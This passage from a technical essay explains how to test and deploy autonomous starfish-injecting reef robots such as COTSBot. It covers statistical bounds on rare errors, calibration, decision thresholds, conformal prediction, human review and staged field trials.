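A real second pass would probably be worse. The starfish left after the first pass are likely to be the well-hidden ones, for which recall is lower. If the errors come from particular corals that look like starfish, the robot may inject the same corals again.

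With each pass, the number of right injections falls while the number of wrong ones hardly changes. A manager can calculate in advance when another pass would make as many wrong injections as right ones. This happens when the ratio of starfish to other objects, π/(1 − π), equals the false positive rate divided by the recall, F/R. For the robot with a false positive rate of 1 percent, that point comes at 1 percent prevalence, before the first pass begins. With a rate of 0.01 percent, it comes when about one object in 10,000 is a starfish.

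### What a small trial can show

The error rates have so far been treated as known, but a trial can only estimate them. If a robot examines 100 non-targets and wrongly accepts one, the estimated error rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 5.4 percent. If the true rate were at the lower limit, only 2.5 percent of such trials would produce one or more errors, and if it were at the upper limit, only 2.5 percent would produce one or none.

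With 99 percent recall and 1,000 starfish among 100,000 objects, the lower limit means about 25 wrong injections and a precision of 98 percent. The upper limit means about 5,400 wrong injections and a precision of 16 percent, so the trial can't show whether the robot is fit for release.

The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), is misleading here. For one error in 100 it runs from minus 1 to plus 3 percent, and for no errors it has zero width. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that it can remain unreliable even with large samples. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, a nominal 95 percent interval from 592 trials contains it only 79 percent of the time. They recommend several alternatives, including the Wilson interval, which gives 0.2 to 5.4 percent for one error in 100. They don't recommend the "exact" interval used above, but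 it guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, which is a reasonable requirement when errors can cause harm.

A test with no errors does not rule out a substantial error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

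To show a false positive rate below 0.1 percent, a team therefore needs to test the robot on about 3,000 non-targets without an error. One error raises the total to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. Showing a rate below 0.01 percent, which gives 99 percent precision at 1 percent prevalence, takes about 30,000 non-targets without an error. These totals include only non-targets, so starfish that the robot injects correctly don't count towards them.

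The rule of three is one-sided, so the whole 5 percent chance of error lies above the bound. A two-sided interval puts 2.5 percent at each end, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses a two-sided interval to show that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a success rate as low as 83.2 percent.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any error. When a treatment has no recorded harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If divers find only half of the wrongly injected corals, 3,000 trials with no known error put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.2 percent, not 0.1 percent.

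Recall is harder to measure in the field because targets are rare. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of randomly chosen objects people have to label is inversely proportional to the targets' prevalence. To measure a recall of about 90 percent with a standard error of 2 points, a team needs about 225 starfish. Finding that many takes about 22,500 labelled objects if 1 percent are starfish, and about 225,000 if 0.1 percent are.

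### Many frames of a few animals

Video frames of the same animal aren't independent trials, because a sea cucumber that looks like a starfish in one frame probably does in the next. A robot that processes seven images a second collects 3,000 frames in about seven minutes, but they don't count as 3,000 independent trials.

Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

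design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of observations in each group and r is the correlation between observations in the same group. If r is 0, an error in one frame makes an error in another no more likely. If r is 1, the frames of an animal are all right or all wrong together. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth.

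Suppose a robot makes no errors on 2,400 frames of 100 non-target animals, with 24 frames of each and a correlation of 0.9 between frames of the same animal. The design effect is 1 + 23 × 0.9 = 21.7, so the frames are equivalent to about 111 independent observations. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 2.7 percent on the error rate. Treating every frame as independent would give 0.125 percent.

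The team can't estimate the correlation between errors, r, from a trial without errors, so it has to assume a value. The cautious choice is 1, which counts each animal once and gives a bound of 3 percent. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains, for patients grouped by clinic, that measuring more than one person in a group adds no information if everyone in it is identical.

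Animals can also be grouped by reef and by day, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* groups livestock by farm. If the 100 animals come from five reefs, 20 from each, and errors on the same reef have a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the 100 animals give about as much information as 34 independent ones. Adding reefs would help far more than adding animals from the same five.

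When a trial does contain errors, a team can estimate from the data how much the grouping matters. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which tests programs that predict what happens next in a video, uses 27,000 trials drawn from a smaller number of videos. It picks whole videos at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original set, and then recalculates the score. Doing this many times shows how much the score would vary with a different set of videos. A starfish team could do the same with whole reefs or dives. The method fails when there are no errors, because every new set also has none and the interval's width is zero.

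### Averages that hide bad conditions

Even a precisely measured error rate may not apply to the next dive. Suppose a robot examines 10,000 independent non-targets, most of them in clear water.

| Water | Non-targets | Wrong acceptances | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Turbid | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| All | 10,000 | 39 | 0.39% |

The overall false-positive rate of 0.39 percent is too high for clear water and too low for turbid water. At 1 percent prevalence and 99 percent recall, precision would be 91 percent in clear water and 25 percent in turbid water, or less if turbidity also reduced recall. A manager who saw only the average would expect about 39 wrong injections per 10,000 non-targets in turbid water but get about 300.

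An average can also make the better of two robots look worse. Suppose a second robot has an error rate of 0.05 percent in clear water and 2 percent in turbid water, both lower than the first robot's. If its makers test it on 4,000 non-targets in clear water and 6,000 in turbid water, it makes 122 errors, an overall rate of 1.22 percent. That is three times the first robot's overall rate, because a larger share of the second robot's test was in turbid water.

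Teams should therefore report errors separately for each *stratum*, meaning each set of conditions likely to affect them, such as clear or turbid water, day or night, and familiar or new reefs. Each stratum needs enough trials. If a robot makes no errors on 3,000 non-targets but only 200 of them were in turbid water, the bound for turbid water is 1.5 percent. The more strata a team checks, the more likely it is that at least one will look good by chance. To have 95 percent confidence in ten bounds at once, a team can use 99.5 percent confidence for each, which raises each bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n.

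If a team defined a stratum for every combination of water, light, reef and season, most strata would contain no test data. The team has to choose the few that matter most and restrict the robot to those in which it has shown an acceptable error rate.

### Errors per object, per hectare and per mission

A false positive rate depends on what the team counts as an object. Suppose a robot wrongly injects six corals. The rate is 0.1 percent if the team counts the 6,000 coral-sized objects that the robot passed. If the team instead divides the same images into 600,000 patches, most of them bare sand, the rate falls to 0.001 percent, although the robot has done the same harm.

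Errors per hectare don't have this weakness, because nobody has to decide what to count as a non-target. They can also be used to estimate the damage to expect on a given reef. Errors per mission matter to whoever approves the next dive and inspects the reef afterwards. The table assumes 2,000 non-target objects per hectare and three hectares per mission.

| False positive rate per object | Wrong injections per hectare | Wrong injections per mission | Chance of at least one per mission |
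|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 60 | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 2 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 45% |

The last column assumes errors are independent. If they cluster on reefs with coral that is easily mistaken for the target, more missions will have no errors and a few will have many, so a team should publish the number of errors in its worst mission as well as the average.

All three figures should come with the number of starfish killed and an estimate of the number missed. A robot could have very few wrong injections per hectare because it rarely injects anything.

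The rule of three also applies to area. If a robot makes no wrong injections over n independent hectares, the upper bound on its rate of wrong injections is about 3/n per hectare. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 per hectare therefore takes 15 hectares without an error. At 2,000 objects per hectare, that is the same 30,000 non-targets as before.

### Are such trials too large to run?

People often object that nobody can run trials on this scale. According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), robot researchers typically manage only 10 to 60 trials in each setting, because people have to reset the scene each time. The objection is right for very rare failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to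 show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers.

A starfish robot is much easier to test. Its errors are less serious, so the limit can be much higher, and it passes thousands of non-targets in every dive. If it records its decisions without carrying them out, people have to check only the objects it would have injected, since it can't wrongly inject something it rejected. The main difficulty is finding enough different reefs and days for the trials to count as independent. Three methods can reduce the testing needed, but each requires assumptions that the simple trial doesn't.

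### Using earlier evidence

Bayesian methods start with a *prior* distribution, which expresses how plausible each error rate seemed before the trial, and update it with the trial results. A common prior for an error rate is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which works as if the team had already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* trials. After *k* errors in *n* new trials, the parameters become *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*.

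The choice of prior has a large effect when a trial produces few or no errors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that even priors meant to be neutral can give very different bounds after a trial without errors. Putting the 95 percent bound at 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 error-free attempts with a prior of a = b = 1, but about 1,900 with a = b = 0.5, also a standard choice.

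They recommend priors based on real knowledge instead. Zhao and colleagues offer a more cautious method for people who can't justify a whole distribution. The assessor states only a probability θ that the error rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least confidence in the robot. After n trials without an error, the odds that the rate is at or below the required limit p are at least

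θ/(1 − θ) · ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))ⁿ

Each error-free trial multiplies the odds that the robot meets the goal by slightly more than 1. For 95 percent confidence, those odds have to reach 19 to 1. Suppose the limit is an error rate of 0.1 percent and the goal is 0.01 percent. An assessor who starts 90 percent sure that the robot meets the goal needs about 830 error-free trials. One who starts 10 percent sure needs about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the rule of three requires. Prior evidence can therefore cut the number of trials by more than two-thirds compared with that rule, but only if the evidence is strong.

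It is hard to see what would justify 90 percent confidence in an error rate of 0.01 percent for the starfish robots. Their published accuracy of 99.4 percent has no stated test set, and error rates in the camera-trap studies more than doubled at new sites. The method also assumes a constant error rate and independent trials.

The same problem arises when the robot moves to a new reef or gets new software. In Zhao and colleagues' driving example, an assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the car meets the safety goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality in one city. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing there. At 99 percent certainty it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80 percent about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor now relies on a belief about how the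 two cities compare, which is weaker than the original belief about the car.

Winkler and colleagues also show that overestimating the false positive rate isn't always cautious. A blood-screening programme for newborns gave its first positive result for a very rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. They calculated a 1.8 percent chance that the baby had the disorder when they used the rule-of-three bound as the false positive rate, and 5.3 percent when they used their best estimate of the rate. Assuming too many false positives leads to fewer injections by a starfish robot, which is the safer mistake, but it could lead a wind turbine operator to dismiss a real eagle.

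### Choosing which objects to check

A team with hours of recorded footage can label fewer objects by choosing which ones to check. In *stratified sampling*, it divides the objects into groups and samples from each group. In *importance sampling*, it picks likely errors more often, then gives each object picked this way a smaller weight to compensate. An object that was ten times as likely to be picked as in a random sample counts for a tenth as much.

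*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified sampling with importance sampling. On a standard set of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1 percent of the time, the combined method with 100 labels had about a ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling. But on a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores used to pick cases did not predict the errors well.

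For a starfish robot, these methods are most useful for finding misses, since people can check every proposed injection anyway. Suppose the robot rejects 98,000 objects, 3,000 with middling confidence scores and 95,000 with low ones. The team checks 500 from each group and finds 20 starfish among the middling-scoring objects and none among the low-scoring ones, so it estimates that the robot missed 120 starfish. By the rule of three, however, the rate in the low-scoring group could still be as high as 0.6 percent, which would mean up to 570 more misses. This design is therefore worst at finding the starfish that the classifier confidently rejects.

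The estimate is unbiased only if every object has some chance of selection, the team knows that chance, and the labels are right. Even a well-designed sample can't include a reef or a look-alike that the robot never filmed.

### Stopping early

A *sequential test* lets a team check results as they arrive and stop once the results are clear enough, which an ordinary fixed-size test doesn't allow. Suppose a robot's actual false positive rate is 0.1 percent and its makers run batches of 3,000 trials until one has no errors. Each batch has a 5 percent chance of having no errors, so they have a 40 percent chance of getting an error-free batch within ten batches.

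In the classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the team compares an acceptable rate with an unacceptable one. With rates of 0.01 and 0.1 percent and a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, the test works roughly as follows:

- If there are no errors, the robot passes after about 3,270 trials.
- If there is one error, it passes after about 5,830.
- If there are two errors within the first 1,840 or so, it fails at once.

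A good robot therefore needs slightly more trials than under the rule of three, and the method saves trials only when a bad robot fails early. Those savings are still worthwhile because each extra trial of a bad robot takes time and, if the robot is really injecting, damages coral.

Recent work on sequential tests in robotics mostly compares two control programs. *Physical AI* calculates that a fixed-size trial needs about 356 runs of each program to distinguish success rates of 60 and 70 percent. The test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* needs up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores other than pass or fail. Such tests can help a team choose between two versions of its software, but the better version can still inject too many corals.

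A sequential test requires the team to fix the stopping rule before the first trial, and it assumes that the trials are independent and the error rate stays constant. If the developers retrain the classifier halfway through, the earlier trials tested a different classifier, so the count has to start again.

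## Deciding when to act, wait or ask a person

Whether a confidence score of 0.9 justifies an injection depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that the object is a target, W the harm from a wrong action and M the harm from a miss.

If the robot acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it moves on, it misses a target with probability p, at an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to

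p > W / (W + M)

The threshold depends only on how much worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a coral. If a wrong injection is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.99. For the eagle cameras, a miss is the worse error. If missing an eagle is 20 times as bad as stopping a turbine unnecessarily, the turbine should stop whenever the probability of an eagle exceeds 1/21, or about 0.05.

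For a starfish robot, p should be the probability that the injection will succeed, not only that the animal is a starfish. Suppose the robot is 97 percent sure of a starfish wedged under a ledge but has only a 90 percent chance of hitting it. The chance of a good injection is then 87 percent, which is below 0.95. (This treats a needle in the coral as being as bad as injecting the wrong animal.)

Hitting some non-targets also does more harm than hitting others. Suppose a poison trap for feral cats gives a passing animal a 97 percent probability of being a feral cat, 2 percent of being a fox and 1 percent of being a quoll, a protected marsupial. Count missing a cat as 1 unit of harm, poisoning a fox as 0 and poisoning a quoll as 500. The expected harm is then 5 if the trap fires and 0.97 if it doesn't, so it should not fire even though it is 97 percent sure the animal is a cat.

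### What the mistakes cost

The bile-salt solution costs only about three cents per starfish, according to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Crown-of-thorns starfish control guidelines* (2014), so the robot's limited supply matters more than the price of a wasted dose. COTSBot carries two litres, enough for 200 injections according to ASME, so if half go into coral it can kill at most 100 starfish before refilling. A needle stuck in coral is worse still, because a diver has to free it.

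The harm from a miss depends on when someone will next search the same place. The guidelines advise returning every four to five days at first to find missed starfish. A starfish that eats 10 square metres of coral a year eats about 0.14 square metres in five days, so missing it does little harm if the next visit finds it. If nobody returns for a year, it may eat 10 square metres and also breed. A robot should therefore use a higher threshold on a reef that divers are about to visit than on one they will not reach.

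### Does the poison harm anything else?

IEEE Spectrum describes the one-shot poison as "harmless to everything else on the reef", and Digital Trends makes much the same claim for RangerBot's injection. If a mistaken injection did no harm to a coral or sea cucumber, W would be little more than the price of a dose.

The main laboratory evidence comes from Rivera-Posada, Caballes and Pratchett (2013), in *Lethal doses of oxbile, peptones and thiosulfate-citrate-bile-sucrose agar (TCBS) for Acanthaster planci*. They put fish, corals, sea urchins, sea cucumbers and other starfish into four tanks, each with two crown-of-thorns starfish. They injected one of the two on the first day and the other on the fourth, using a different chemical or strength in each tank. After 12 days, none of the other animals showed signs of disease.

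The researchers injected only crown-of-thorns starfish. Their experiment tested whether a dying starfish harms its neighbours, which matters when the right animal is injected, but not what happens when another animal is injected by mistake. Rivera-Posada and colleagues explain that bile acids kill cells by damaging their membranes and mitochondria. Other animals' cells have these too, so there is no obvious reason to expect a sea cucumber to survive an injection.

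Even for neighbours, the sample was small, with only eight blue sea stars across the four tanks. None became ill, but that is compatible with a true illness rate of up to 31 percent. The guidelines also recommend 10 grams of bile salts per litre, somewhat more than the 8 grams of ox bile per litre in the strongest bile solution used in the tanks.

Field studies also found no short-term harm to other marine life, but they too involved injections into the right animals, so they don't show the effects of injecting the wrong one. According to the guidelines, surveys before the large-scale use of bile salts found no immediate effects on fish, corals or other invertebrates. Bostrom Einarsson, Bonin and colleagues (2018), in *Environmental impact monitoring of household vinegar-injections to cull crown-of-thorns starfish, Acanthaster spp*, monitored reefs for six weeks after vinegar injections and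 found no change in coral cover, coral disease or fish numbers. They had injected starfish at densities far above those of a natural outbreak.

Injecting the correct target can still have a side effect, because injected male crown-of-thorns starfish may release sperm. Pratchett, Caballes and colleagues (2025), in *Rates of Spawning and Mortality Using Contrasting Methods*, injected starfish in tubs near the start of the breeding season. Within 24 hours, bile salts had killed all 23 animals injected with them, but 4 of the 11 males released sperm. So did 7 of 10 males injected with vinegar, compared with 2 of 41 males before any injection. The only females that spawned were those given a hormone-like stimulant. Sperm in the water can prompt nearby starfish to spawn, but the experiment contained the sperm, so it couldn't show how often this happens on a reef.

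The bile salts estimate is based on 11 males and has a 95 percent interval of 11 to 69 percent, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Pratchett and colleagues still think that stopping the cull for the whole breeding season could do more harm than good, and *Vinegar injections can be used safely to control outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish* (2024) supports using vinegar even at the spawning peak. In the threshold rule, the risk of spawning reduces the benefit of a correct injection, which lowers M and raises the threshold for part of the year.

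These studies support the claim that an injected starfish does little harm to the animals around it. They are not evidence that a wrong injection is harmless, so a manager choosing W should assume that one may kill the animal injected.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The threshold rule needs a real probability, and a classifier's confidence score often isn't one. To check calibration, a team sorts answers on held-out images into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of answers that were right. If answers in the top bin have an average score of 0.96 but only 80 percent of them are right, the classifier is overconfident there. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps:

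ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, n the total, a_b the share that were right and c_b the average score.

A robot that injects starfish can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still make many wrong injections. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 objects are sand and ordinary coral, all correctly given a starfish score near zero. The other 1,000 have an average starfish score of 0.97, but only 600 are starfish. The ECE is only about 0.004, yet if the robot injects all 1,000, 400 of the injections will be wrong. The team should report calibration separately for scores above the robot's threshold, which requires many high-scoring cases. If 95 of 100 such objects turn out to be starfish, the true share could still be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent.

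The simplest correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw score by one number, T, before the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The team chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on validation images. Raw scores of 4 for starfish, 1 for coral and 0 for sand give a starfish probability of 0.94, which drops to 0.74 with T = 2. The most likely class stays the same, but a robot with a threshold of 0.9 would no longer inject the starfish.

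This correction can fail on another reef. A local coral might get the same raw scores as a starfish, and then no value of T can lower the coral's probability without also lowering the starfish's. In the camera-trap study by Jeon and colleagues, the model's average confidence at a site was only moderately related to its accuracy there, so a threshold of 0.95 would have produced different error rates at different sites.

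### Correcting a score for rare targets

Scores also depend on how common targets were in the images used for training or calibration. The correction is easiest with odds, which are p/(1 − p):

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of a target in the field / odds of a target in training)

Suppose half of the training images showed starfish, so the training odds were 1. A calibrated score of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, then means that an object with this appearance is 19 times as likely to come from the starfish images as from the others. If 1 in 100 objects on the reef is a starfish, the field odds are 1/99. Multiplying 19 by 1/99 gives corrected odds of about 0.19, and the probability is 0.19/1.19, or about 0.16. A robot that relied on the uncorrected score and injected these objects would be wrong about five times out of six.

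An object needs a score of about 0.9995 to reach a corrected probability of 20/21 on this reef. Few teams have enough labelled objects to check whether their scores are accurate so close to 1.

The prevalence is an estimate. If it is 2 percent, the same object has a 28 percent probability of being a starfish, but if it is 0.5 percent, the probability is only 9 percent. A cautious operator would use the low end of the range and reduce the estimate as the cull removes starfish.

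The formula assumes that only the proportions of starfish and other objects have changed, and that both look as they did in training, so it can't account for a new look-alike. A team that calibrated the scores on ordinary survey images from the same reef shouldn't correct them again, because those scores already reflect how rare starfish are there.

These corrections matter less when a score only guides a search. Bainbridge and colleagues explain that the COTS Surveillance System's map marks detections green for scores of 50 to 60 percent, yellow for 60 to 70 percent and red above that. A crew can send a snorkeller to a red mark without knowing the exact probability that the detection is correct, but a robot that gives injections needs that probability to decide whether to act.

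### Combining several frames

In the particle filter that Dayoub and colleagues built in 2015, each guess, or particle, has a position x_i and a weight w_i. The program moves the particles from frame to frame by *sparse optical flow*, which means following a limited number of points in the image. It then multiplies each weight by the random forest's probability of a starfish at that position, f(x_i), and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

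w_i ← w_i · f(x_i) / Σ_j w_j · f(x_j)

Suppose three particles start with equal weights and the forest gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Their new weights are 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. If the next frame gives the same probabilities, the first particle's weight rises to 0.69 and the last one's falls below 0.01, so the weight concentrates on the position with the highest probability.

The weights show where the starfish is if there is one, but not whether there is one. Probabilities of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.01 on a coral would produce the same weights. To decide whether to inject, a robot also has to use the forest's scores themselves, or include "no starfish here" among the possibilities.

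A second frame of a coral that looks like a starfish is nearly a copy of the first, so it adds almost no evidence. If frames were independent, a few would be enough to overcome the rarity of starfish. With starfish at 1 in 100, one frame whose evidence favours a starfish by 19 to 1 would give a probability of 0.16. Two such frames would raise it to 0.78 (odds of 361 to 99), and three to 0.99.

Suppose a classifier accepts 95 percent of starfish and about 5 percent of other objects in a single frame, and the robot injects only after three acceptances in a row.

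| Cause of the false positives | False positive rate after three frames | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chance errors in each frame | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1% of non-targets always look like starfish, the rest give 4% chance errors | 1% | 46% |

Both rows assume that the classifier's misses are independent. In the second row, requiring ten frames instead of three would remove the remaining chance errors but none of the persistent ones, and the robot would miss more real starfish.

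Viewing a target from a different side helps identify it more than hovering for another second. Li and colleagues note that some starfish are visible only from certain camera angles, and a coral may likewise resemble a starfish from only one angle. COTSBot gets a new view when it descends to inject, but its cameras don't focus well at that distance, so its last images before injecting are among its worst.

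### Leaving some cases undecided

A robot can also put off the decision, which is called *abstention*, and take another look or ask a person. If asking carries a loss of A and the person is always right, asking is better than acting when A < (1 − p)W, and better than moving on when A < pM. With M = 1, W = 20 and A = 0.2, the robot should move on below a probability of 0.2, inject above 0.99 and ask in between. With these values of M and W, asking is never worthwhile if A is more than about 0.95. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, asking is worthwhile over a narrower range of probabilities.

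COTSBot had a simple form of abstention. Dayoub told Vision Systems Design in 2015 that when the robot was unsure whether something was a starfish, it photographed the object for a person to check later, and the answer went into its training data. This takes little effort and collects the hard cases that training most needs. However, the robot photographed only objects it was unsure about, so a coral it confidently mistook for a starfish would not be among the pictures. If the robot also photographed every object it injected, the pictures would include these mistakes, and a full load of poison would add only 200 pictures.

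To see what abstention achieves, a team ranks the test cases by confidence and plots the error rate among the decided cases against the share decided. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| Share decided | Wrong decisions | Error rate among decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 8% |
| 80% | 24 | 3% |
| 50% | 5 | 1% |
| 20% | 2 | 1% |

As the confidence threshold rises, the error rate falls quickly at first, because most mistakes have low confidence, and then stops falling. The last two mistakes have high confidence, so stricter thresholds mainly discard correct answers. For an injecting robot, the team should draw this curve only for objects the robot classifies as starfish. Including every patch of sand would make the error rate look tiny, because sand is easy to reject.

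In Fergus's African test, SpeciesNet named a species in 57 percent of images, and 6.4 percent of those names were wrong, which gives one real point on such a curve. That error rate is still above the 5 percent that a threshold of 0.95 allows, and someone would have to deal with the 43 percent of images in which it named no species.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The usual recipe has four steps:

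1. Take n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each one, calculate an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here α is the acceptable share of failures.
4. For a new image, keep every class whose error score would be no higher than the cut-off.

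With 99 images and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. An object with probabilities of 0.94 for starfish and 0.05 for coral gets the set {starfish}, so the robot can act. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.35, the set is {starfish, coral}, so the robot should wait or ask a person.

The sets contain the right class at least 95 percent of the time, even if the classifier is poor. A poor classifier produces larger sets. But the guarantee is an average over all objects. If 1 in 100 objects is a starfish, a program could leave "starfish" out of every set and the sets could still contain the right class 99 percent of the time.

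A robot that injects starfish needs a limit on how often conformal prediction gives a non-target the set {starfish} alone. The team can set this limit by calculating the cut-off for "not a starfish" from non-targets only, which makes α an upper limit on the false positive rate. This method needs at least 1/α − 1 non-targets, so it still requires the large samples needed for rare targets. A limit of 0.01 percent, for example, takes 9,999 independent non-targets.

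It also assumes that the labelled images and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them was equally probable. Frames from one dive are not exchangeable with frames from a new reef, because the water and corals differ. Using one image per animal and many reefs makes the assumption more plausible. Some versions give more weight to labelled images that resemble the new conditions, but they require a good estimate of how conditions have changed, and no weighting can make up for a look-alike that is missing from the labelled images.

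### Noticing unfamiliar objects

Because softmax uses only the differences between raw scores, an unknown species can get a high probability even when it matches every class poorly. One remedy is to look at the size of the raw scores as well. The *energy score*, written here so that a higher value means a better match, is

E = log Σ_k exp(s_k)

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a starfish probability of 0.94 and E = 4.1. Scores of 1, −2 and −3 give the same probability, but E is only 1.1. A robot set not to act when E is below 2 would inject the first object and leave the second. Another method compares the network's internal description of the object, a long list of numbers, with those of the training images, and the robot does not act if even the closest one is very different.

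Either way, the team has to choose the cut-off using familiar images. If it rejects the lowest-scoring 5 percent of these images, the robot will treat about 1 in 20 ordinary objects as strange. The share will be higher in murky water, where a real starfish may look unlike anything in the training set.

Such checks are weakest against the most dangerous unfamiliar objects, those that resemble the target. An unknown fish differs from a starfish in many ways, but an unknown spiky coral may produce high starfish scores and an internal description close to that of a real starfish. A detector that rejects 99 percent of random unfamiliar photographs could still accept most of these corals. A fair test removes several look-alike species from the training data and measures how many of them the robot rejects.

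### Asking a person

In COTSBot's first reef trials, a cable linked the robot to a boat with WiFi. Researchers watched through its cameras and checked every identification before approving each injection (Ticha, 2016, *New killer robot set to destroy pests on the Great Barrier Reef*).

The cable was necessary because seawater absorbs radio waves within a very short distance. Sound travels much farther but carries little data. At 10,000 bits a second, an assumed but realistic rate for an underwater sound link, a compressed 50-kilobyte picture of one object takes 40 seconds to send. One uncompressed colour image from COTSBot's 1.3-megapixel camera would take about 52 minutes. A robot without a cable could send small pictures of a few doubtful objects, but not live video. It could hover while it waits. A cable removes this limit on data but ties the robot to a boat and can snag on coral.

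When the robot chooses which images to send, the reviewer can veto a wrong injection but can't notice a starfish the robot didn't flag. A tight crop can also mislead the reviewer, since a few starfish arms under a ledge look much like some sponges. The reviewer needs to see the surroundings, a scale and views from more than one angle, and should preferably have a "can't tell" button that makes the robot move on.

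A person reviewing detections may have little attention to spare. On the COTS Surveillance System, the observer who checks detections on a tablet also lets out and reels in the cable, keeps it clear of the motor and warns the operator of coral ahead. At 2 to 3 knots, the boat travels 10 to 15 metres in ten seconds. Limited attention does little harm in a survey, because the system stores the pictures and the crew can check them again in the evening, but an injection cannot be undone.

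Reviewing is also tedious. The robot with 99 percent recall and specificity, on a reef with 1,000 starfish among 100,000 objects, proposes 990 right injections and 990 wrong ones. At five seconds each, a person needs two and three-quarter hours to check them. If the person approves all the right injections and stops 90 percent of the wrong ones, 99 wrong ones remain and precision rises to 91 percent. If fatigue means the person stops only 70 percent, 297 remain and precision is 77 percent. Psychologists have found since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, so some drop is likely.

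As a robot becomes more accurate, the person reviewing its proposals may come to trust it even in the cases where it is wrong. If 99 of every 100 proposals are right, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99 percent of the time. Hiding the robot's confidence score until the reviewer has answered reduces the temptation to agree.

An operator can measure both effects by mixing pictures of known look-alikes into those the reviewer checks, and counting how many the reviewer approves early and late in a shift. The number of injections people refuse is also useful, because it shows how many wrong ones the robot was about to make. Vision Systems Design and Ticha both describe people approving COTSBot's injections, but neither reports how many they refused.

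## Field trials before a robot acts alone

Having a person approve each injection is one of several stages a team can put between the laboratory and a robot that acts alone. Each stage adds a real-world condition that the previous one lacked.

| Stage | What the robot does | What the team can learn | What it can't learn yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Classifies stored images | Recall and precision on those images | Effects of the robot's own movement and camera |
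| Bench test | Runs its hardware over models or photographs | Timing, aim and mechanical faults | Errors caused by real water and living look-alikes |
| Shadow trial | Crosses the reef and logs its decisions without acting | Recognition errors in real conditions | Whether the needle would have hit |
| Human-confirmed action | Proposes injections for a person to approve | How many proposals are wrong, and how often the needle misses | What happens when nobody checks |
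| Monitored autonomy | Acts alone while people watch | Whether the whole cycle works unaided | Rare errors, and errors in untested places |

A *shadow trial* is a field trial in which the robot makes its decisions but doesn't carry them out. The team can count the wrong injections the robot would have made, even if there are hundreds, without harming any coral. The starfish also stay alive, so divers can search the same area afterwards and find those the robot missed.

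### COTSBot's route to the reef

The QUT team ran its bench tests on 3D-printed models and then on vinyl photographs, because live crown-of-thorns starfish have venomous spines. The photograph tests revealed a fault that tests on stored images could not have. According to ASME, when Dunbabin set the injector too low, the needle went through the photographs and into the floor.

The classifier rejected the printed models, which also shows a weakness of decoys. A classifier can reject a plastic starfish and still recognise live ones, so a low score on decoys may mean only that they are poor imitations.

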